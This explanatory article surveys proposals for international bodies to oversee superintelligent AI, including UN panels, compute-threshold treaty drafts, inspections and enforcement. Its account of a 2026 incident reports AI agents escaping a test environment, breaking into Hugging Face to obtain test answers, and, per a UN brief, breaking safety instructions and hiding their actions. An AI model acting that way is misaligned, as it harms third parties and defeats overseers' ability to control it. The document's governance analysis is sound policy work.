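# Supranational bodies for monitoring the development of superintelligent AI

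## What a supranational AI body is and why governments are discussing one

A supranational body for artificial intelligence (AI) would have authority above that of any single government over how companies and states develop the most capable AI systems. No such global body exists, though the European Commission holds some of these powers within the European Union (EU). The United Nations (UN) has a scientific panel on AI and a forum for talks, but neither can oblige a government or a company to do anything. People disagree on whether the world needs something stronger, and some of the confusion arises because they use "superintelligence" and "international agency" to mean quite different things.

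### The technology in question

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Developers' definitions vary, but according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the term usually means a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities. The US government now uses it much more broadly. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Giella, the order takes its definition from existing law, which describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that humans set. That definition includes spam filters, so an American "Super Intelligence" programme may have nothing to do with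 superintelligence.

An overseer today could examine frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "general-purpose" to describe models that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images and operating a computer. The report is a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, which governments initiated at a summit on AI safety.

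A model consists of model weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set these numbers in a training run, in which a computer processes an enormous body of data and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model performs well. Anyone who has the resulting file can run the model, and a developer cannot take back weights it has published.

Training needs compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply, mostly in large data centres. The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of a leading AI chip of the mid-2020s, would need about 3,200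 years to do that much arithmetic, and a hundred thousand of them running at full speed would need about twelve days. Few organisations can assemble so many chips, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

This concentration makes compute an attractive but imperfect basis for a threshold, meaning a level at which a duty, check or prohibition begins. According to the same review, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from further training after the main run and from extra compute at the time of use. A rule that counts only the FLOP of the main run would miss both.

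### Supranational and intergovernmental bodies

A supranational body makes decisions that bind its member states, or firms within them, without needing each state's consent to each one. The standard example is the European Commission, the EU's executive. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, the Commission can demand information from the developer of a frontier model and fine the company without any national government's approval. The member states consented in advance, when they ratified the EU treaties.

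An intergovernmental body, like most UN agencies, acts only as far as its member states agree. The International Telecommunication Union, for example, brings governments together to agree on technical recommendations for communications networks, but a recommendation has no legal force in a country until that country adopts it. Such an agency can have a large staff and considerable influence and still have no power over a member that refuses.

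The distinction between intergovernmental and supranational bodies is not absolute. The UN is an intergovernmental organisation, yet its Security Council can issue orders that every member must obey. A state can also leave a supranational body, as the United Kingdom left the EU in 2020. The distinction still matters because many plans for a "global AI regulator" describe an intergovernmental body whose members could ignore its decisions.

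### Five things a body could do

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, listed eight functions that international institutions might perform. Three of them (safety research, building frontier models and widening access to them) concern making and sharing the technology. The others mostly concern oversight. With some regrouping, and with enforcement separated out, they give a scale that runs from the least intrusive function to the most:

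1. Assess the science. The body gathers evidence on what AI can do and how it might cause harm, then publishes its findings. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members, does this now. Its reports are "non-prescriptive", in the words of the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It can work from public evidence, so no company has to open its doors.
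2. Convene states. The body gives governments a regular place to compare policies and negotiate. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance has this job. The Security Council has also met on AI, and *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records three such meetings between July 2023 and April 2025, all without a vote.
3. Set standards. The body writes common rules, for instance on which evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do) a developer should run before release. Governments and companies then choose whether to follow them.
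4. Verify. The body checks that a party is keeping a rule, using evidence which that party does not fully control. Inspectors might visit a data centre, examine records of a training run or test a model themselves.
5. Enforce. The body acts against a party that has broken a rule, by means of a fine, exclusion from a market or trade sanctions.

Governments can agree to standards far more easily than they can accept verification, which means letting outsiders see things that they or their companies would rather keep private. Ho and colleagues expected adequate monitoring to be "highly difficult" across major geopolitical divides, though they thought the safety of advanced systems could be a shared interest of the major powers.

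Verification is also easy to confuse with enforcement. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) treats verification as a separate question from how nations should respond to a detected violation. Existing institutions often divide these tasks. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but only the Council can impose sanctions that bind all UN members.

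A body also does not have to move through the scale in order. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands already restrict sales to China of AI chips or the machines that make them, which is a strong form of control over compute that does not depend on any international safety standard.

### How law could create one

Founders have five main legal routes, and their choice largely settles which functions the body can perform and on whom.

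A new treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and it reaches companies indirectly, through the laws each member passes to carry it out. Its advantage is that states can write anything into it, including inspections and penalties, and the stricter proposals tend to take this form. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes three such proposals, each of which would create a new agency, commission or organisation. The drawbacks of a treaty are that it takes time and that any state can stay out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts only one binding international instrument on AI so far: the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States have signed it, but it binds only those that ratify it, and it leaves each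 party to implement its principles domestically.

A resolution of the UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, is much quicker. The Assembly can set up a new body and pay for it from the UN budget, and it created both the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue with one resolution in August 2025. But it cannot order governments or companies to cooperate. Its first resolution on regulating AI, from March 2024, only "encourages the private sector to adhere to applicable international and domestic laws" (quoted in *Silicon Sovereigns*, 2025), which companies already had to obey. This route therefore suits bodies that assess AI, convene discussions or set voluntary standards.

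Unlike the General Assembly, the Security Council can make decisions that every member state must carry out under the UN Charter. Once it finds a threat to peace, it can impose sanctions or authorise force. It has used this power to create inspectorates, including one for Iraq in 1991, and in 2004 it required all states to pass laws to keep non-state groups from getting weapons of mass destruction. Like treaties, its decisions normally apply to companies through national law. But a decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. The United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, can therefore each block any measure against themselves.

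States could also give an existing agency a new mandate, which saves the years it takes to hire staff, agree on a budget and settle voting rules. For example, a UN conference approved the IAEA's statute in 1956, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 later expanded the agency's role. But an agency cannot give itself the right to inspect, and the IAEA's wider role depended on states joining this second treaty. Governments have so far asked for much less on AI. In the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement of September 2024, they requested a proposal for an office that would coordinate the UN's AI work from existing resources. The compact did not mention an agency, according to *Silicon Sovereigns*.

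EU legislation is the only one of these routes that binds companies directly. An EU regulation applies in all 27 member states, including those that voted against it, and the Commission or national authorities can penalize companies that break it. It also applies to foreign companies that offer their products in the EU. It cannot bind governments outside the EU, and its power over a foreign developer depends on that developer wanting European customers. A laboratory that trained a very capable model in Texas or Hangzhou and kept it for internal use would be largely outside its reach.

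### The Hugging Face incident and the 2026 debate

The idea of an international AI agency is several years old, and the UN Secretary-General backed it in June 2023. In May 2025, according to *Silicon Sovereigns*, there was still no political appetite for anything as elaborate as an IAEA for AI. An incident in the summer of 2026 then made the idea a higher priority.

On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an unusually automated attack had hit its systems. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that the company had gone to the police without knowing who was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attackers were its own AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction. For a test of how well its models could hack, OpenAI had switched off safeguards that normally block such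 behaviour. The models escaped the closed test environment and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion.

The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already named publicly, and a more capable research prototype, which the company later deactivated. On 28 July, OpenAI added that its models had also entered a small number of accounts on other online services. The immediate damage was limited. The company and two independent research firms published technical reports on 26 August, though Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed to matters that OpenAI had still not disclosed.

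The UN's scientific panel devoted its first brief to the incident. It concluded that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity and, more seriously, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) objects to that emphasis, arguing that corporate oversight failed and that the panel sidelined an established remedy, corporate liability. National courts and regulators may be enough if OpenAI was simply careless. But if the training methods are at fault, developers in any country that use similar methods have the same problem, which strengthens the case for common standards.

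The incident is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because the models had the narrow goal of cheating on a test and humans stopped them. But it did expose a gap in oversight. No worldwide body had the authority to demand OpenAI's records, and the public learned the cause from the company's announcement.

*Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) gives a chronology of how the debate reached the UN in September. On the 21st, the panel released its brief and 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control. On the 22nd, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On the 23rd, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Council for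 common standards and a fast system for reporting incidents, and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei also wanted ways for states to verify one another's commitments. Both requests go well beyond what the UN's present AI bodies can do.

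## The case for a treaty that halts superintelligence and sends inspectors

Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for rules under which companies could keep building more capable models. Others want governments to stop the companies. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from technology, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until the public strongly supports building it and scientists broadly agree that developers can do so safely. A month later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turned that demand into a draft treaty with numerical limits, inspectors and penalties. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. A version published in conference proceedings in July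 2026 keeps the same main limits.

### Why the authors want a halt

Scher and colleagues argue that developers do not know how to align a very capable system, meaning how to make sure it pursues the goals its makers intended. Developers train a model rather than write its behaviour line by line. Training sets hundreds of billions of weights or more, and no one can tell from them why the model did something, or edit them to give it a particular goal. Scher and colleagues also point to failures at much easier tasks. Users can still word a request so that a model does what its developer tried to prevent, and models sometimes lie to users or exploit flaws in a task's scoring.

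An AI system far more capable than people, with goals of its own, might take control permanently. It could kill everyone deliberately, for instance to stop humans from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. The authors think that humanity could probably survive the other dangers of AI, such as mass unemployment or new biological weapons, but that it could not recover from this one.

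The treaty's proponents rest their case on the size of the stakes. They do not try to prove that a catastrophe will happen, and they leave the full argument about alignment to other work. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Nuclear regulators demand strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely than that. The survey figures are judgements and nobody has measured the risk, but the argument only requires the probability to be more than tiny. Someone who puts it at one in a million, or who expects developers to solve alignment along the way, has much less reason to accept a halt.

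The authors reject waiting for clearer signs of danger because nobody can predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability. Waiting also makes control harder, because once someone has trained a system that can do AI research on its own, or cause a catastrophe just by running, banning new training is no longer enough. Inspectors would also have to monitor what existing models do. The authors therefore want to halt development before recursive self-improvement begins, when AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Forecasters they cite gave median dates between 2028 and 2033 for the automation of AI research.

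They think national law cannot halt superintelligence, because a country that stops alone only changes who builds it first. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. A joint American and Chinese pause, with no enforcement elsewhere, might delay superintelligence by a couple of years. Every developer can reason that others would continue if it stopped, so even those who fear the result keep going.

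Promises between the United States and China would not hold either, since each would assume that the other was hiding chips. Voluntary registration is also doubtful, because some owners would refuse. Remote monitoring through the chips themselves is not yet secure against an owner who wants to cheat. The remaining option is to send inspectors with physical access to the machines.

### What the Institute's draft would prohibit

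The draft has fifteen articles. The first forbids members to develop superintelligence or to let anyone in their territory do so. The second defines it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No one could safely test for that, so the drafters treat any unauthorised development beyond their limits as an attempt to build it. In practice the limits do the work:

| Training run | Rule |
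|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training, above 10^23 FLOP, of a model already trained | Prohibited |

The upper limit is less than a hundredth of the compute used in the largest runs of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that the paper places near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP, three times the limit. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The draft leaves them in use, partly because many developers had already published the weights, and the limit of 10^23 FLOP stops anyone from improving them much. The draft defines training as any process that changes a model's weights, which closes one of the gaps in rules that count only the main run. It sets no FLOP limit on the compute that a finished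 model uses to answer questions.

A developer planning a run in the middle band would have to hand over its training code and an estimate of the total FLOP, and give the new authority's staff supervised access to its data. It could use only techniques on an approved list. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to agree in writing before the run began.

These rules would fail if developers could train on machines nobody knew about. Members would therefore have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and sixteen of them cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university laboratory owns. The threshold follows from the training limits. An unregistered cluster of sixteen H100s, working at half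 its top speed in a low-precision format, would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, where monitoring begins, and about two years to perform 10^24, where the ban begins.

Each member would submit a register of its clusters and update it every 90 days. The register would list their locations, types, quantities and any available serial numbers. Owners would keep their chips, but those with smaller clusters might have to move them to a bigger site and use them remotely. Large data centres could stay where they are. The authors admit that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

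Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement, which gives governments a reason to join. Taiwan is a difficult case because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its own territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an existing arrangement with the IAEA and the United States, under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

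The most contentious part of the draft restricts research. It rests on an estimate, drawn from past trends, that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After four years a developer would need 81 times less, so a model that once took 10^24 FLOP would take little more than 10^22, which sixteen H100s could perform in nine days. If the trend continued, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. The draft therefore restricts four kinds of work: much better methods for training general-purpose models, methods for spreading training across scattered sites, advances in making AI chips, and designs for faster or more efficient chips. Officials would sort projects into research they monitor and research they ban, and nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned research. Checking would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and auditors placed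 inside high-risk organisations.

### Who would inspect, and what would follow a violation

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would set policy and the budget. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would keep the register of chips, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. The Council would appoint the body's Director-General for four years, renewable once. In an emergency, the Director-General could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. The two countries would do much of the inspecting themselves. Besides approving training runs, they would interview researchers, supply the auditors and keep using their own satellites and spies.

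The body would be supranational for smaller members, which would have to accept decisions they had not approved, but intergovernmental for the United States and China. The Council, where both sit, acts only by consensus, and each of its members can veto the technical body's decisions. Any member can request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site, but the Council has to approve it. China and the United States could therefore each block inspections of suspected sites on their own territory. Inspectors would still be present at declared facilities, but a secret project would be somewhere else.

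A dispute would begin with an inquiry, which the accused state would have five days to answer. If the Council then confirmed a violation, it could order extra monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. Members could also act on their own if they had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, even if the offender had not joined the agreement. They would start with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could use cyberattacks or military force against the facilities involved. They would have to limit harm to others, explain their actions publicly and stop once the activity stopped. The Council would review what they had done.

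MIRI defends military action as a last step by arguing that governments that took the threat seriously might attack anyway, and that the agreement gives them other things to try first. This reasoning is plausible when the target is a small state with a hidden data centre. But military action against the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power, and the Council could not confirm the violation without the accused state's vote.

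### The treaty that accompanies "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Much of the Institute's wording comes from an earlier text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, published in September 2025, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. Both texts set the same training limits and 16-chip threshold, twice the number that the book calls clearly safe.

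The book's treaty differs from the Institute's proposal mainly in who holds power. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency with its own inspectors and a council of fifteen. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat, and elected states would fill the other ten. Most decisions would need only a majority, and no member would have a veto. Eight states could therefore send inspectors to a site in Texas or Hangzhou. The host would have to admit them within 24 hours, but it could reject individual inspectors and would face at most twenty such visits a year. The agency would keep details of training runs to itself unless it found a violation, whereas the Institute's technical body would share them with the US and Chinese governments.

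The book's research restrictions are also wider than those in the Institute's later draft. They cover any improvement in the methods used to create frontier models, even one that only makes AI cheaper to use, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The draft restricts only work that would "materially advance toward" superintelligence or undermine verification.

The earlier treaty would be harder on the great powers, so they would be less likely to sign it. The Institute chose a small council because it thinks no agreement can work without the two leading countries, and because fewer vetoes make it easier to change the rules quickly. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, also on the book's website, argues that any government that understood the danger would want to join. It cites North Korea, which broke international law to build nuclear weapons but has never used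 them against an enemy. The example is a poor fit because a treaty on superintelligence would have to stop countries from building it, and North Korea did build its weapons.

### How the halt would begin and end

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt the whole agreement at once. In MIRI's outline, the United States and China first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, start tracking chips within their own borders and fund research on verification. They then set up secure channels between senior officials and notify each other before major training runs. After that they negotiate limits, test inspection methods together and write the results into an agreement that other countries can join. The annotations to the book's treaty advise against such smaller steps, on the ground that the situation is already out of hand.

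Neither draft has an end date. The Institute's authors think a halt could last for decades, and they list conditions that might justify lifting it:

- Alignment researchers have a record, over several years, of solving the problems they set out to solve.
- Experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence.
- Strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
- Any further development takes place in a cautious project under global monitoring.

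Governments might add other conditions, for example on unemployment or the concentration of power. None of these conditions has a defined measure, so somebody would have to judge when the world had met them. Fundamental changes to the agreement need the Council's consensus, so the United States or China alone could keep the halt in place. The second condition is the hardest, because experts would have to agree on how methods work for systems far beyond any they could test. The technical body may authorise larger runs for safety evaluations, which would help, but each run would also bring the world closer to what the agreement is meant to prevent.

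A country could leave after giving 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to help the others make sure it no longer had the means to build superintelligence.

Some people with similar fears want to slow the race rather than halt it. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July essay by six authors, including Thomas Larsen and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. They want development to take, in Larsen's words, "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The Institute accepts that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but it plans for a longer one because governments can end a long halt early if alignment turns out to be easy.

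### The cost to useful research

Limits this low would stop much valuable work. No one could train a new general-purpose model even at the scale of DeepSeek-V3, and an engineer who designed a more efficient AI chip could be breaking the law. The authors accept much of this. They list lost benefits among the drawbacks of their plan, along with leaks of sensitive information, damage to industry and giving up the American lead, and they call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea".

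They reply that people could keep using existing models and could train small ones freely. The technical body could also approve larger runs, even above 10^24 FLOP, for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars. They would rather set the limit too low than too high because nobody knows where the danger begins, and the same amount of compute will produce a more capable model in a few years than it does now.

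This answers the objection fairly well for specialised systems. The answer is weaker for general-purpose models, because their value comes largely from doing many kinds of task, and the draft is meant to freeze that general capability. The argument for accepting this loss rests on the risk of extinction, so readers who doubt that risk will think the draft gives up too much.

### What could make the limits fail

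According to the paper, the agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it when it was written, but the paper concedes that progress could overtake it. The threefold yearly trend is only an average, and a single discovery can do much more. By one estimate the paper cites, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of about seven. A different approach to AI might need far fewer chips from the start. Models can also improve by using more compute when they answer, which a limit on training would not restrict. In a talk on the same plan, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledged that it is hard to verify whether a given piece of AI work is benign or dangerous.

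The proposed treaty would leave existing models available because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to advance superintelligence much merely by running. The Hugging Face incident a year later showed that newer models can do harm merely by running, and a treaty that began now would leave such models in use. If one of them could cause a catastrophe, then by the same reasoning inspectors would need to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them.

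The political will for a treaty is also missing, as Scher and colleagues still state in the abstract of the 2026 version. MIRI replies that many policies look impossible until governments suddenly adopt them, and suggests that a near miss or public pressure could prompt such a change. The Hugging Face incident was arguably a near miss, but two months later President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

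### The campaign for a ban

Campaigners are trying to create that political will. In a poll that accompanied the October 2025 statement, 64% of American adults agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the present lack of regulation (Fortune, 2025). The statement's signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, an ally of Trump, to Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The principle has broad support, but people who agree with it could still object to Chinese inspectors in an American data centre.

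ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for a ban on superintelligence, reports on its page *Superintelligent AI* that it has briefed more than 400 legislators in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Germany. More than 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers support its campaign, including Viscount Camrose, a former British minister for AI. They are still a minority, as Britain's House of Commons alone has 650 seats. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, describes them as calling for binding limits "up to a ban", but they have not endorsed the Institute's treaty.

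Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, shares the Institute's fear of losing control but would have the United States ban superintelligence at home first, then build an international agreement on the principle of "trust but verify". The Institute starts with a bargain between Washington and Beijing. Miotti puts more weight on Western countries and friendly democracies, which control most of the supply chain for advanced chips, so a group of them could put pressure on outsiders. Miotti proposes export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence, and does not mention military force. The essay doesn't specify a FLOP limit, a maximum cluster size or the design of an agency, which makes it easier to support but leaves the hardest bargaining for later.

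Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, proposed a similar sequence for the United Kingdom in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), a commentary for the defence institute RUSI. Britain would ban superintelligence at home and then gather a coalition of states. That could build support, but it would restrain few of the leading developers until the United States and China joined.

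Miotti and Browne both find hope in the history of nuclear weapons. Miotti notes that people also predicted nonproliferation would fail, and that no one has detonated a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945. But several more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since then. The Institute's authors regard even one superintelligence outside the agreement as comparable to a mass nuclear exchange, so by their standard a similar record for superintelligence would be a failure. Scher claims only that governments have done similar things "to some extent".

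The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, whose column appears in the same magazine as Miotti's essay, also takes the existential threat from AI seriously, but his worry in *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation* is that people will hand too much authority to machines. He also doubts that superintelligence would cause explosive economic growth, because growth requires more than intelligence, as a separate Persuasion episode explains. That doubt does not weaken the Institute's case, which does not depend on growth. The point about delegation matters more for the design of a treaty, because a limit on training would not stop people from giving too much authority to models that are far from superintelligent, including the ones that the Institute's draft would leave running.

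## The case for a United Nations institution that sets standards and verifies them

Supporters of a UN institution want a body that every country can join, whereas the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would put the United States and China in charge and ask other countries to accept their decisions. The supporters would let companies keep building frontier models, but under common safety standards and with some outside check on whether the companies meet them.

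### Why open the body to every country

Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist in Britain, were both involved in the advisory body on AI that the UN set up in 2023. In *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), they expect frontier models to change schools, hospitals and labour markets everywhere, including in countries that have no frontier developer. Most governments cannot meaningfully regulate such models, so many will import rules and tools that others designed. At the UN, these governments would at least have a voice while the rules were still being decided.

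Chesterman and Hall don't think companies can supply this legitimacy. Company leaders now join meetings that governments once kept to themselves, such as the 2026 G7 summit in Évian. Chesterman and Hall would listen to the companies but not let them set the terms. They also want an agency to spread the benefits of AI, because they expect a few countries to capture them otherwise.

The risks also cross borders. A developer in one country can lose control of an AI agent that does damage in another, where the victims' government has no authority over the developer. After the Hugging Face incident, the UN's scientific panel suggested that AI safety may be becoming "a matter of collective security" as well as of corporate governance. National rules help only in part, because the EU, the United States, China, the United Kingdom and Singapore are moving in different directions, and a developer that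 dislikes one country's rules can work in another.

Wide membership might also make inspections easier to accept. American and Chinese companies have obvious reasons to keep each other's officials away from their models. Inspectors who worked for an international agency could still leak secrets, but they would be less likely to leak them directly to a company's main rival.

The obvious objection is that legitimacy would not give a UN institution access to the leading developers, which would still be in the United States and China even if nearly every country agreed on a standard. Chesterman and Hall reply that every state is struggling with a technology that private companies control with little public oversight, so the problem is not mainly one of East against West. That gives both governments a reason to want help with their own companies, but not necessarily from the UN, and President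 Trump has already refused it.

### How the idea of an "IAEA for AI" developed

The usual model for a UN institution on AI is the IAEA, which inspects its members' nuclear sites and also helps them use nuclear technology. Countries without a nuclear industry therefore get help in return for accepting inspections, and supporters of an AI agency hope for a similar bargain.

OpenAI made the comparison famous in May 2023, when three of its leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a short post called "Governance of superintelligence". They wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. This international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or compute and exempt the rest. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed a model. It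 would deal with existential risk and let individual countries decide questions such as what an AI may say. Companies could begin by adopting parts of the scheme voluntarily. The post did not explain who would vote in such an authority or what would make a government admit its inspectors.

Guterres welcomed the idea a few weeks later and then appointed the advisory body. Its final report, "Governing AI for Humanity", came out in September 2024. The members considered an international AI agency but decided not to recommend one at that time. They added that if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. In the meantime, they proposed lighter arrangements, including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund and a small office within the UN. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future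 of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) credit the report with shifting discussion from principles to the design of institutions.

One difficulty with the nuclear comparison is that uranium is scarce and hard to hide, whereas anyone can copy a file of model weights. Later versions of the idea therefore substitute compute for uranium. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, points out that large-scale compute can be detected, measured and withheld, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agency that would monitor how countries regulate their own developers. A companion agreement would stop sales of advanced chips to countries whose rules the agency had not certified. This would give the agency some leverage, though mostly over countries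 that need to import chips.

Altman's position has shifted. In an article for the *Financial Times* on 2 July 2026, he called for a "simple framework" built on a US-led forum. Chesterman and Hall thought this better than nothing, but noted that the article did not mention the UN. Less than three months later, Altman addressed the Security Council.

### What the UN has built so far

The UN most closely followed the two proposals that required the least from its member states. The General Assembly appointed the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, who serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The Panel writes one report a year, plus shorter briefs on urgent matters. Its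 mandate excludes military AI, so it could not assess a frontier model an army built for its own use.

The Panel is unusually free of government control. A UN office for digital technologies coordinates its secretariat, with staff from two UN agencies, but the UN specifies that the secretariat does not direct the science and that the findings do not need UN approval. By contrast, governments review the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line before publication. The AI Panel can therefore work faster and be blunter. But because no government has endorsed its findings, any government can ignore them without contradicting itself.

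The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. The report covers seven areas, including the science of AI, the economy, security and human rights. Its central warning is that present safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. It also warns that policymakers need evidence before they act, but it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. The Panel faces this problem as well, because a body that only assesses evidence will tend to be late.

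Much of the Panel's value is to governments that have no experts of their own. The co-chairs described the report as a common baseline for governments everywhere, according to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) reports the Panel's reasoning that countries that make policy without scientific evidence will fall further behind. The Panel also warned that AI will not benefit people fairly unless governments invest in infrastructure and skills, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*.

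The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is where governments are supposed to discuss these findings. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and scientists, companies and civil society groups took part alongside governments. According to Hickok and colleagues, Guterres used the meeting to announce initiatives including a pledge on child safety, a network to build countries' expertise, a global fund for AI and a scheme for environmental transparency. These respond to the demand for a fairer share of the benefits, but none of them would let a government find out what was happening inside a frontier developer. The Dialogue next meets in New York in May 2027, when Guterres's successor will be in office.

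The September brief on the Hugging Face incident shows what the Panel can do within these limits. Researchers had long warned that AI could escape human control if it had a goal that its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allowed it. Bengio said that all three conditions had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It does not predict that a severe case will occur, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

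The Panel also found that the problem for governments is moving from models to agents. Testing a model alone may miss what it does when it has tools, internet access and hours to work. The Panel wants checks on the whole system around the AI and suggests borrowing from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, which rely on incident reports, independent scrutiny and several layers of protection.

The Panel published the brief two months after OpenAI's disclosure, which is quick for the UN, but it depended on what others were willing to disclose. Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue has any right to inspect, whether by entering a data centre, seeing a training run or testing a model before its release.

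### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

A group of governments asked for more on the day the Panel released its brief. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, had drawn up their appeal to other leaders. Støre had explained the motive to the Norwegian news agency NTB a few days earlier, arguing that the government would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), which carried the interview, connects it with a public warning about the speed of development from Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic.

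The President of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September. It is less than a page long and makes separate requests of companies, governments and the UN's members.

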